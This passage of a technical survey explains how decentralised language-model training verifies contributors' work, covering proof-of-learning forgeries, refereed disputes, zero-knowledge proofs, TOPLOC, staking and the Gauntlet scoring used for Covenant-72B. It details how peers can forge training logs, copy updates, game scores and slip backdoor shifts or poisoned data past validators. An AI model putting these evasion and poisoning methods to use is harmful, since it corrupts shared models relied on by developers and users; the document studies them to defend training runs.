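*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-network system most similar to BTARD, which was built for Bittensor. Like BTARD, IOTA uses Butterfly All-Reduce among untrusted peers and has validators repeat the work of peers chosen at random. But IOTA splits the model into layers, and a central orchestrator assigns the work and decides when peers merge their results. IOTA also hides from peers when a validator is watching them, whereas BTARD makes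 everyone commit before a public draw. Participants in IOTA therefore have to trust the orchestrator in a way that BTARD was designed to avoid.

IOTA's validators also compare results less strictly. They use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so small numerical differences do not count as cheating. Quinque and colleagues presented their results as preliminary and planned to validate them in the production release.

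Similar ideas have since appeared in work on auditing a single trainer. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that the trainer commit to the parameters, data and optimiser state at every step, and that verifiers occasionally challenge the trainer. The trainer commits to the data and optimiser state with hashes, and to the parameters with a geometric fingerprint that lets a verifier later link a saved copy of the model to its training record.

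## Checking that the work was done: recomputation, disputes and proofs

BTARD compares gradients by their hashes, so it works only if honest peers repeating the same computation get identical bits. Different graphics cards often give different bits, so anyone who checks a peer's work by repeating it has to allow for the differences or eliminate them.

### Why two honest machines disagree

Training uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

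Real formats keep more digits, but a training step involves billions of additions. A graphics card divides each long sum among many parallel cores, and cards with different designs divide it differently. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) add in *Verde* that even on one card, the order of addition can depend on how the numbers are arranged in memory. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so the differences can build up.

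The easiest remedy is for the verifier to repeat the work and accept the reported result if it is within a set tolerance of its own. IOTA's validators do this when they compare the directions of two vectors. A tolerance adds no work for the trainer, but it must exceed the largest difference that honest machines produce, so a cheat can make any change smaller than that difference without being detected.

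Arun and colleagues instead make every machine add in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. Their software library, RepOps, lets different cores compute different entries at the same time, which does not affect the result, but it adds the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order. Different graphics cards then produce identical bits, so a verifier can compare hashes.

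RepOps leaves some cores idle, so it is slower than standard software. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on a 40-gigabyte A100, a data-centre card, and 374% longer on a 16-gigabyte T4, a weaker card. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. The published version also handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single card per machine, whereas developers usually train large models in 16-bit formats on many cards at once.

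A third method, which Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh published in 2024, keeps a log of rounding decisions. The trainer and the verifier both calculate with extra digits and then round to the usual precision. Their results nearly always round to the same number, but they can differ when the exact value lies close to a rounding boundary. If one machine gets 0.1249999 and the other 0.1250001, rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer records which way it rounded in such cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

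According to Arun and colleagues, this adds 20 to 40% to the training time of GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and produces 18 megabytes of log per step. That is less overhead than RepOps adds, but the method works only if hardware differences never spread beyond the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. It also requires more precise arithmetic than the training needs, so it loses much of the benefit of low-precision formats.

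### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

BTARD checks work while training is under way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a method for checking it afterwards, in which the trainer keeps a log that lets others repeat any part of the run. Every k steps, the trainer saves the model's parameters. It also records which examples it used in each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, so that it cannot change the log later and nobody else can claim it. The verifier proceeds as follows:

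1. It applies a statistical test to confirm that the initial parameters are random, as the trainer claims. If training began from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
2. For each epoch, or pass through the data, it measures how far the parameters moved between one saved checkpoint and the next.
3. It repeats the steps behind the Q largest movements, starting each time from the saved parameters.
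4. It accepts the log if every result falls within the tolerance of the corresponding checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest training usually proceeds in small steps, while a forger who joins unrelated pieces has to make a jump somewhere. Checking takes fairly little computation. If an epoch has 400 steps, with a checkpoint every ten, the verifier reruns 50 steps to repeat the five largest movements, an eighth of the total. Storage is a bigger problem. Over 200 epochs, the trainer would save 8,000 copies of the model, or 32 terabytes for a billion parameters at four bytes each.

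The method is useful only if forging a log takes at least as much computation as training. Jia and colleagues argued that it does, because working backwards from a finished model through each step of gradient descent takes at least as much computation as going forwards, but their argument doesn't cover forgers who avoid gradient descent altogether.

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) made up a series of checkpoints leading to the finished model, then altered the training examples until a training step on them led from each checkpoint to within the tolerance of the next. In their more practical version, the checkpoints were so close together that the altered examples only had to produce a gradient near zero.

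Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on loose settings, such as 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. It failed when they made both values ten times smaller. The verifier should choose these settings, not the forger. However, the team, which included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, also found a much simpler forgery that worked regardless of the settings.

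A forger can draw a straight line from a random starting point to the finished model, place closely spaced checkpoints along it and report a learning rate of almost zero. Suppose a parameter goes from 0 to 1 through 1,000 checkpoints, and the tolerance is 0.01. The verifier starts from the checkpoint at 0.500 and repeats the training. The learning rate is so small that the parameter hardly moves, so the verifier gets 0.500. The next logged value is 0.501, and the difference of 0.001 is well within the tolerance.

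The forgery works even if the verifier repeats every step, and the data in the log can be random. Each forged update takes about one arithmetic operation per parameter, which is less computation than passing a single batch through the model. A stricter tolerance would only force the forger to use more checkpoints, and if it were too strict, the verifier would reject honest logs.

A second attack targets verifiers that check the largest updates. The forger performs five genuine updates per epoch with a high learning rate, which makes them the largest, and fabricates the rest. A verifier that checks the top five then checks only genuine updates. Choosing which steps to check at random, after the trainer has committed to the log, removes this weakness but not the first one.

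Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require better theory about how rounding noise affects training. It is also unknown whether someone who has the finished model can construct a fully valid log with less computation than training requires. These attacks are harder in a shared training run than with a single trainer, because the protocol can fix the starting parameters, the data and the learning rate, so a peer can no longer choose them to make its log consistent. A peer can still add a small harmful shift within the tolerance, which has to cover all the rounding differences that build up over, say, 30 local steps.

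### Settling a dispute without repeating the run

A validator that recomputes a whole segment of training needs a machine about as powerful as the peer's. Refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described in 2013, avoids this. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

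The referee relies on the fact that both providers began from the same state. If they ended in different states, there must be a step where they still agreed at the start but no longer agreed at the end. Suppose the job has 1,024 training steps and one provider cheats at step 700. Both have committed to a hash of the model after every step, and the referee repeatedly compares the hashes at the midpoint of the disputed range:

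| Round | Checkpoint compared | Hashes | First differing step lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

Each round halves the range, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The referee does no training during these rounds.

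Arun and colleagues adapted this method to machine learning in a system called Verde. Hashes are short, so their providers send many at once and need fewer rounds. With 32 hashes at a time, narrowing a dispute from 1,024 steps to one would take two rounds. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model with its optimiser data takes about 15 seconds, so the providers also avoid doing it after every step. They save only a few checkpoints during the run, and if there is a dispute, they repeat the disputed segment and save more. If they save 20 checkpoints each time, they repeat less than 6% of the run in a dispute. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but storing that model's parameters takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

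Once the referee knows the step, it could repeat that step itself, but it would have to download the whole model and have enough memory to train it. Verde therefore continues the search inside the step, which consists of a long series of operations such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, the providers list the type of operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the two lists differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

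- If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the saved checkpoint or to an earlier operation, on which they still agreed.
- If they agree about everything but the output, the referee asks for the inputs and computes that one operation.

Only the last case requires much computation, and it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The providers cannot change their claims between the two searches, because the hash of each checkpoint covers the whole list of entries. Verde combines the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. A provider can prove that an entry belongs to the tree by disclosing a few intermediate hashes.

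All of this requires honest providers to produce identical bits, so Arun and colleagues built RepOps, which runs floating-point operations in a fixed order. Two providers training the billion-parameter model on A100 cards would together use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run, because duplication doubles the computation and the fixed order multiplies it by another 1.67. Disputes add little further computation.

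The guarantee fails if all the providers collude or make the same error, because no dispute arises. Two providers that rent machines in the same data centre might well share a fault. Arun and colleagues also left open how to pay providers for taking part in disputes, and how to run the referee on a blockchain such as Ethereum, which does not support floating-point arithmetic.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

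A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a second provider. The trainer attaches a short proof to its result, and anyone can check within seconds that the result follows from the committed model and data, without seeing either. In federated learning, this would let a validator check work on data it is not allowed to read.

To make such a proof, the trainer first rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of the equations concern large sums, because every entry in a matrix product is one. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Suppose a trainer claims that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, with x and y each either 0 or 1, add up to 11. (The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6.)

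1. The trainer adds up over y only and sends the result, 5x + 3. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 3 and 8, and the verifier confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4, for which 5x + 3 = 23. The trainer now has to show that f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = 23.
3. The trainer sends f(4, y) = 7y + 8. The values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 2, for which 7y + 8 = 22, and calculates f(4, 2) = 22 itself.

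If the trainer had claimed 12, it would have needed to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at one point at most, so a random x almost certainly leaves the trainer with another false claim, which the verifier detects at the end with its own calculation. The method saves no work with four terms, but for a billion terms it takes only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the last value comes from the trainer's commitment to its data. A hash can replace the verifier's random choices, so the trainer can produce the whole proof alone.

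For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the trainer instead shows that every pair of input and output it used appears in a public table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that proofs take so much computation because they must cover every intermediate value and use large whole numbers instead of the short floating-point numbers that graphics cards process fastest.

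| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | one complete training step | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA (2025) | language models, 3 to 13 billion | one step of LoRA fine-tuning | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | language model, 13 billion | the finished model's score on 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main operations |

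The three systems prove different things. Kaizen covers a full step of ordinary training, but only for a small network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 13 billion parameters by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only small matrices added to it. The proof still covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. By the figures Xia and colleagues give, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, plus a few minutes to commit to the model. The 13-billion-parameter case did not fit on a 40-gigabyte card and needed an 80-gigabyte one, which few volunteers have at home.

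In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts it. The trainer does not prove the training itself, so the computation required does not depend on the length of the training run. The total time of 131 seconds is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data. A good score is evidence that the model is useful, but not that the trainer used the agreed data or did the work itself.

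Generating these proofs still takes far too long for shared pretraining. A peer in the Covenant-72B run sent an update after 30 local steps. At 249 seconds a step, the proofs alone would take about two hours, and the 249-second figure is for LoRA on a much smaller model.

Proofs of inference, in which a model only produces output, are improving much faster. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token. Xia and colleagues cite a company that reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one data-centre card, which is about 20 times faster per token for a model more than twice as large. Proofs of training may not improve as much, because they must also cover the backward pass and the optimiser.

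Checking a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the trainer, its hardware or another provider, but it does require trust in the cryptographic assumptions and in the software that translated the training step into equations. If the equations are wrong, a valid proof doesn't show that the step was done correctly. A hospital could also make up records, commit to them and then prove that it trained on them correctly.

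### Attested hardware

The fastest way to check a peer's work is to have its processor sign a record of which program it ran. Some processors contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed and that the owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor runs the training program in a protected area of memory, hashes the program and signs the hash with this key. A validator can then confirm which program ran by checking the signature with the manufacturer's public key, without repeating the computation. The slowdown is small compared with that of any cryptographic proof.

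The validator then depends on the manufacturer, which could sign a false statement or lose control of its keys, and on the chip having no flaws. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting in May, warns that current products offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering. Such enclosures may be feasible in a guarded data centre, but in a permissionless run the possible attacker owns the machine and can take it apart in private.

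According to the same summary, present systems are generally unsuitable for training the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes. Only some AI processors have the feature, so requiring it would exclude many of the people an open run is meant to attract. As with the other methods, a correct signature does not show that the peer fed honest data to the program.

### TOPLOC: checking text instead of gradients

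Prime Intellect made checking easier when it trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 2025 by having volunteers send text instead of gradients. The model learned by reinforcement learning. Volunteers' machines used the current model to write answers to mathematics and programming problems, a program scored the answers, and a separate group of machines updated the model to make good answers more likely. Validators only had to confirm that the right model had written the volunteers' answers.

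They used TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published the same year. As a model generates text, its last layer produces thousands of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). For every 32 tokens, the volunteer's machine selects the 128 largest activations and encodes their positions and values in a polynomial. The polynomial takes up 258 bytes, while sending all the activations for the same tokens would take 262 kilobytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

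In TOPLOC, a validator passes the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks whether the largest activations appear in the same places, with nearly the same values, as those recorded when the text was generated. Rounding differences barely affect the largest activations, but another model, another prompt or lower precision changes them noticeably. Checking is much faster than generating the text, because a model must generate tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, but can process a finished text all at once. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every substitution they tried and raised no false alarms.

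A volunteer could exploit the same difference in speed by letting a small, fast model write the answer and then passing the text through the correct model to obtain valid activations. The validators therefore also checked how likely the correct model was to choose each token, since text from a weaker model contains too many unlikely choices. Another check caught answers that were cut short to save work. To stop volunteers from picking easy problems, the system determined each volunteer's problems from its address and the step number.

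Xia and colleagues classify fingerprints of activations as methods that need little computation and give a statistical guarantee, not a cryptographic one. Tests show that known tricks fail, but nobody has proved that every trick will. The method also works only for tasks in which strangers generate text. In pretraining, peers contribute gradients, and a validator has no finished text from which to recompute them quickly.

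### Making cheating unprofitable

Checking everything is usually too expensive, so most systems check a random sample and punish anyone they catch. Suppose a peer gains g by cheating once, a check catches it with probability p, and it then loses a stake S that it deposited in advance. On average, it loses money by cheating if

p · S > (1 − p) · g

With p = 5% and g = 1, the condition is 0.05 · S > 0.95, so the stake must exceed 19. If the chance of detection is 1%, the stake must exceed 99, and at 50% it need only exceed 1. The same thresholds apply to a peer that keeps cheating until it is caught, since at p = 5% it succeeds 19 times on average before losing its stake. The system can therefore check less often if it requires larger stakes, but this excludes people who cannot afford them.

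The probability p is specific to the form of cheating the attacker chooses, so it can be far smaller than it appears. *PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) describes a blockchain on which a peer trains a model, commits to the new parameters with a Merkle tree and publishes a compressed copy. Others confirm that the compressed model predicts a small sample of data better than before. The system then picks a random block of the full model, which the peer must disclose so that others can compare it with the compressed copy. The peer loses part of its stake unless the holders of two thirds of all stake approve the update.

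At ten megabytes per block, a 27-billion-parameter model has 10,800 blocks. When one block is tested at random, a peer that falsifies half of them has a 50% chance of being caught. A peer that falsifies only one has a 1 in 10,800 chance, so deterring it would require a stake about 10,800 times the gain. Orlicki suggests testing several blocks, which raises this chance in proportion to their number. Under the voting rule, anyone with more than a third of the stake could also make honest peers lose their deposits by withholding approval. The paper estimates costs but does not report a training run.

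Large stakes also make false alarms expensive. If an honest peer has a 1% chance of failing a check because of a rounding difference or a faulty card, a stake of 19 costs it 0.19 per check on average. That may be more than it earns, in which case a careful volunteer would stay away. A system therefore needs fixed-order arithmetic, or a tolerance wide enough for the hardware honest peers use, before it can confiscate deposits.

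The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants money from the system. A competitor who wants the run to fail, or someone who wants a backdoor in a widely used model, may be willing to lose the stake. If the backdoor is worth 1,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, the stake must exceed 19,000 to deter the attack, but the operator cannot know what the backdoor is worth to the attacker. No stake is large enough if p is zero, as it is for a harmful shift smaller than the tolerance or for correct training on poisoned data.

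## Paying contributors by how much they lower the loss

A validator can check that a peer did the prescribed work by recomputing its update, but this check also rejects improvements on that work. A peer that trained on twice as much data as required would get a different result from the validator's and appear to have cheated. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Gauntlet that lets peers produce updates however they like. A Gauntlet validator measures how much an update lowers the model's loss. Peers can use more data, tune the learning rate or write faster software, and they earn more if their updates improve.

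Measuring the loss also takes less compute than recomputing the update. In the Covenant-72B run, each update came from 30 training steps of 192 text sequences, so reproducing one would mean training on 5,760 sequences. To measure the loss, a validator only has to run the model on a small sample of text before and after applying the update, without computing gradients.

Researchers had already used the loss to filter out bad updates. *Zeno* (2018) gives each gradient g the score

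f(x) − f(x − γg) − ρ‖g‖²

where x stands for the model's parameters, f for the loss on a small sample, γ for the learning rate and ρ for the strength of a penalty on long gradients. The server averages the n − b gradients with the best scores. *Zeno++* (2019) describes a variant that rejects every gradient whose score is too low. Gauntlet adds ratings that carry over from one round to the next, and pays peers according to them.

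### How a validator scores an update

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, in a subnet called Templar. Training proceeds in rounds, which lasted 84 seconds according to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the subnet. Each peer uploads its update to its own cloud storage and publishes the read key on the blockchain. Validators ignore any upload that arrives outside the put window, a short period at the end of the round.

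In every round, the validator runs some cheap checks on a large number of peers. It confirms that the update arrived on time, with the right dimensions and number format. It also checks that the peer is training the current version of the model. For this, the peer sends two parameter values from each tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator compares these N values with its own:

SyncScore = (1/(αN)) · Σ |θ(validator) − θ(peer)|

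Here α is the learning rate. In the first large run, peers used only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so every parameter moved up or down by exactly α per round. If α is 0.001 and the peer's values are off by 0.004 on average, the score is 4, which is above the limit of 3, and the peer must be at least four rounds out of step. A peer more than three rounds behind may still pass, because upward and downward moves in the same parameter cancel out.

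The main measurement takes more computation, so the validator makes it for only a few randomly chosen peers per round. It applies a peer's update Δ to a copy of the model and calculates

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

on a random sample of the training data. A positive score means that the update lowered the loss. The validator takes the sign of each entry here too, so a peer cannot raise its score by scaling up its update.

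The step length β is smaller than the learning rate used in training, because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ = 1, its loss is θ², and a peer correctly reports a positive gradient. A step of 0.5 lowers θ to 0.5 and the loss from 1 to 0.25, so the update scores 0.75. A step of 3 lowers θ to −2 and raises the loss to 4, so the same update scores −3. Lidin and colleagues found that long steps also made the ranking of peers inconsistent.

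Scores from different rounds are hard to compare even with short steps. A typical update may lower the loss by 0.010 in one round and by 0.002 in another, so a peer's average would depend on when the validator tested it. Within a round, however, better updates usually ranked higher. The validator therefore ranks the peers it has tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. As with chess ratings, a player gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. With the resulting LossRating, the validator can compare peers it has never tested in the same round.

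In the first large run, validators could test five peers per round. Learn Bittensor reports that about 200 graphics processors took part. If each had been a separate peer, it would have been tested once every 40 rounds, or about every 56 minutes. Some participants exploited such gaps between tests by working well until they had a good rating and then switching off their machines. The quick checks address this because the validator runs them every round on all peers whose updates currently count.

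### Exposing copied updates

A copied update lowers the loss as much as the original, and anyone can read the originals in cloud storage. Payments based on LossScore alone would therefore go to both the copier and the peer that did the work.

To tell them apart, the system assigns each peer its own data for each round, which the peer must include in its training. The validator then calculates LossScore twice, once on the assigned data and once on random data. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so an honest update should do better on the assigned data. The validator keeps a running average of the results:

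μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old results fade. Suppose an honest update lowers the loss by 0.012 on the assigned data and by 0.009 on random data. The difference is positive, so the result is +1. A peer that gets +1 in 80% of its tests and −1 in the rest has a μ of about 0.6. A copier's update comes from somebody else's data, so it tends to lower the loss about equally on the copier's assigned data and on random data. The copier therefore gets +1 and −1 about equally often, and its μ stays near zero.

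The peer's overall score is μ times its LossRating, so a copier scores close to zero even if the copied update is very useful. Failing any of the low-compute checks multiplies a peer's μ by 0.75, and five failures in a row reduce μ to 24% of its former value. New peers start at zero, so a cheater who returns under a new identity has to pass the tests before earning anything.

### From scores to payments

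If sₚ is the score of peer p and s_min the lowest score of any peer, then peer p receives the share

xₚ = (sₚ − s_min)² / Σ (sₖ − s_min)²

of the payment, where the sum runs over all peers. The exponent of 2 is meant to encourage people to pool their machines into one strong peer. Suppose that scores are proportional to computing power and the lowest score is zero. An owner of ten graphics cards who runs them as one peer scores 10 and has a weight of 100. Running them as ten peers that score 1 each gives a combined weight of only 10. If everybody else's weights add up to 100, the owner receives half of the payment in the first case and 9% in the second. With an exponent of 1, the owner's weight would be 10 either way.

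Real scores depend on rankings and need not be proportional to computing power. The formula can also reward copying. Suppose an honest peer scores 10 and a copier scores 0. Their weights are 100 and 0, so the copier earns nothing. If a third peer scores −10, that becomes the lowest score, the weights become 400, 100 and 0, and the copier receives 20% of the payment. A copier could cause this by registering a second peer that deliberately fails the data test. Setting negative scores to zero would prevent it.

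The exponent may also fail to deter some owners with many identities. The test shows only that a peer's training included its assigned data, so an owner could train one update on the data assigned to ten identities and submit it under all ten. Each copy would probably pass and earn the high weight of a strong peer. Validators could reject identical files, but the owner could make the files differ by adding small random changes.

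The 15 peers with the highest scores have equal weight in the average, regardless of how much each is paid, and the others have none. The validator with the most stake publishes the list of these 15 peers. A rating takes time to fall, so a peer on the list can send at least one harmful update before it loses its place. According to Learn Bittensor, somebody disrupted the whole subnet this way one Christmas Day by sending updates that contained very large values. The developers spent 48 hours repairing the damage and then strengthened the defences.

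In the published system, peers scale every update to the same length, average them and keep only the sign of each averaged value. In the earlier example with nine honest values of 1.0, scaling reduces the attacker's −19 to −1. The average is still positive, at 0.8, so the parameter takes the same step as it would without the attack. In a real model, honest peers disagree about many parameters, and where their values nearly cancel out, one attacker can decide the sign. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, but give no measurements.

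### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

The first large test trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues describe it as the first truly permissionless pretraining run of a large language model. It lasted 20,000 rounds and used FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web pages. The developers supplied a basic training program that processed about 400,000 tokens per peer in each round. Participants were free to improve the program, and in practice they had to, because peers using the unmodified version score too poorly to stay registered, according to Learn Bittensor.

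For comparison, the team trained a similar model on the same data with AdamW, simulating 15 peers with 400,000 tokens each per round. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests of common sense and elementary science:

| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

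The results are almost the same. The organisers did not control how much data each peer used, so the open run may have used up to two thirds more data than the comparison. The models are therefore comparable per round, but not necessarily per token or per unit of computing power. In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than with AdamW, which suggests that participants responded to the payments by processing more data or tuning their settings.

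The payments reward whatever lowers the loss immediately, which is not always best for the finished model. For example, lowering the learning rate often reduces the loss at once but slows later progress. Validators using LossScore would give a higher score to a peer that did this.

Lidin and colleagues also simulated three peers, none of which was trying to deceive the validator. One processed the usual amount of data, one processed twice as much, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. LossScore varied widely from round to round, but the ratings soon separated the three. In an earlier version of the system, peers' copies of the model could drift apart, so a low score could result from either a poor update or a difference between the peer's model and the validator's.

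### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, a team with several of the same members reported Covenant-72B, a model sixty times as large as the earlier one and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues again used Gauntlet to select and pay the peers. Peers compressed their updates 146-fold, so after 20 minutes of training they needed only about 70 seconds to exchange results over connections of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

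Peers no longer reduced the combined update to signs. They scaled each update relative to the median length of that round's updates, so that an unusually long one could not dominate. In the ten-peer example, the parameter would still move in the right direction, but by 0.8 instead of 1.0.

The run was open to anyone, but each peer needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre processors. At least 70 different peers contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It could use up to 20 per round, so the limit alone does not explain why it left out so many. Some updates must have failed the checks or scored poorly, but the published figures do not distinguish attacks from copying, faults and weak work.

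The next table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on seven multiple-choice tests, with no examples in the prompt. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience are the earlier decentralised models with approved participants, while K2 and LLaMA-2-70B were each trained by a single operator in data centres.

| | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
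| Parameters (billions) | 72 | 10 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 71.8 | 55.8 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 43.8 | 35.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 63.3 | 57.0 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
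| MMLU | 67.1 | 32.7 | 24.2 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B did better than both earlier decentralised models on every test. The difference was greatest on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, where Psyche Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B also beat the two data-centre models on some of the seven tests, K2 on three and LLaMA-2-70B on two.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of open participation, because the models also differ in size, data, tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and training method. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which would explain much of its lead. It used little more than half as much as LLaMA-2-70B, but that model dates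 from 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training data.

Training data can change how models compare on MMLU. Covenant-72B's score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 after a final phase of training on selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics. That phase made up only about 1.3% of the tokens, but without it, the model would have scored below both data-centre models. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. They attribute their model's lower scores on some tests mainly to differences in data and training methods, but the same differences could account for its higher scores. A controlled test would train the same model on the same tokens in a data centre, as the team roughly did for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

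The developers also made a chat version, which followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B but solved fewer school mathematics problems than K2's chat version. They fine-tuned it themselves, outside the open run, so its results are weak evidence about training by strangers.

Peers no longer earned a steady income once the model was finished. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the subnet destroyed half of the tokens set aside for peers during the run and 95% afterwards. The remaining 5% went to the winner of a contest to optimise the training software, but the subnet would destroy that share too if it detected cheating. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor in April 2026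 in a dispute over the network's governance.

### IOTA pays for work instead of results

IOTA, another Bittensor subnet for training, pays a fixed amount for each verified piece of work. In the subnet's earlier competition, every participant trained a whole model and whoever had the best model took the entire reward, which encouraged people to keep good models to themselves. Quinque and colleagues wanted participants to cooperate on a single model, each holding only a few layers.

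An IOTA validator repeats a peer's work for one epoch, the period between two full synchronisations of the model. If the results agree, the peer receives a score equal to the number of backward passes it completed. Each score drops to zero after a fixed time, and the peer's share of the payment depends on the sum of its valid scores. If scores last ten hours, a peer that earned 40 points twelve hours ago, 50 points six hours ago and 60 points one hour ago has a total of 110, because the first 40 have expired.

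If scores last longer, peers' income is steadier, but a peer that stops working or starts cheating also keeps earning for longer. Quinque and colleagues' simulations suggested that scores could expire within ten hours if peers synchronised several times an hour. But when IOTA started, a validator could take up to an hour to repeat one peer's epoch, according to Macrocosmos, the company that runs IOTA. At that speed, a validator can check only ten peers before the first score expires.

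Because validators have to reproduce the work, peers lack the freedom they have under Gauntlet to experiment with better training methods, and can earn more only by completing more passes. But their pay does not depend on a noisy measurement of the loss, and it does not fall when their rivals improve.

IOTA also checks how peers combine their results. It divides the parameters of each layer into as many pieces as there are pairs of peers, and gives each piece to one pair to average. Fifty peers form 1,225 pairs, so every peer shares exactly one piece with each of the others. If two peers return different averages for the same piece, at least one of them is wrong, and a peer that cheats on every piece will disagree with nearly every other peer. The duplication also protects against failures, because a piece is lost only if both of its peers fail. If five of the 50 fail, ten pieces are lost,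 or 0.8%.

Peers can still collude under this arrangement by telling each other which pieces they have, although Quinque and colleagues argue that it prevents collusion because peers know only their own pieces. Ten colluding peers form 45 pairs, and each pair could agree on the same false average for its shared piece. That would corrupt 3.7% of the layer without causing any disagreement.

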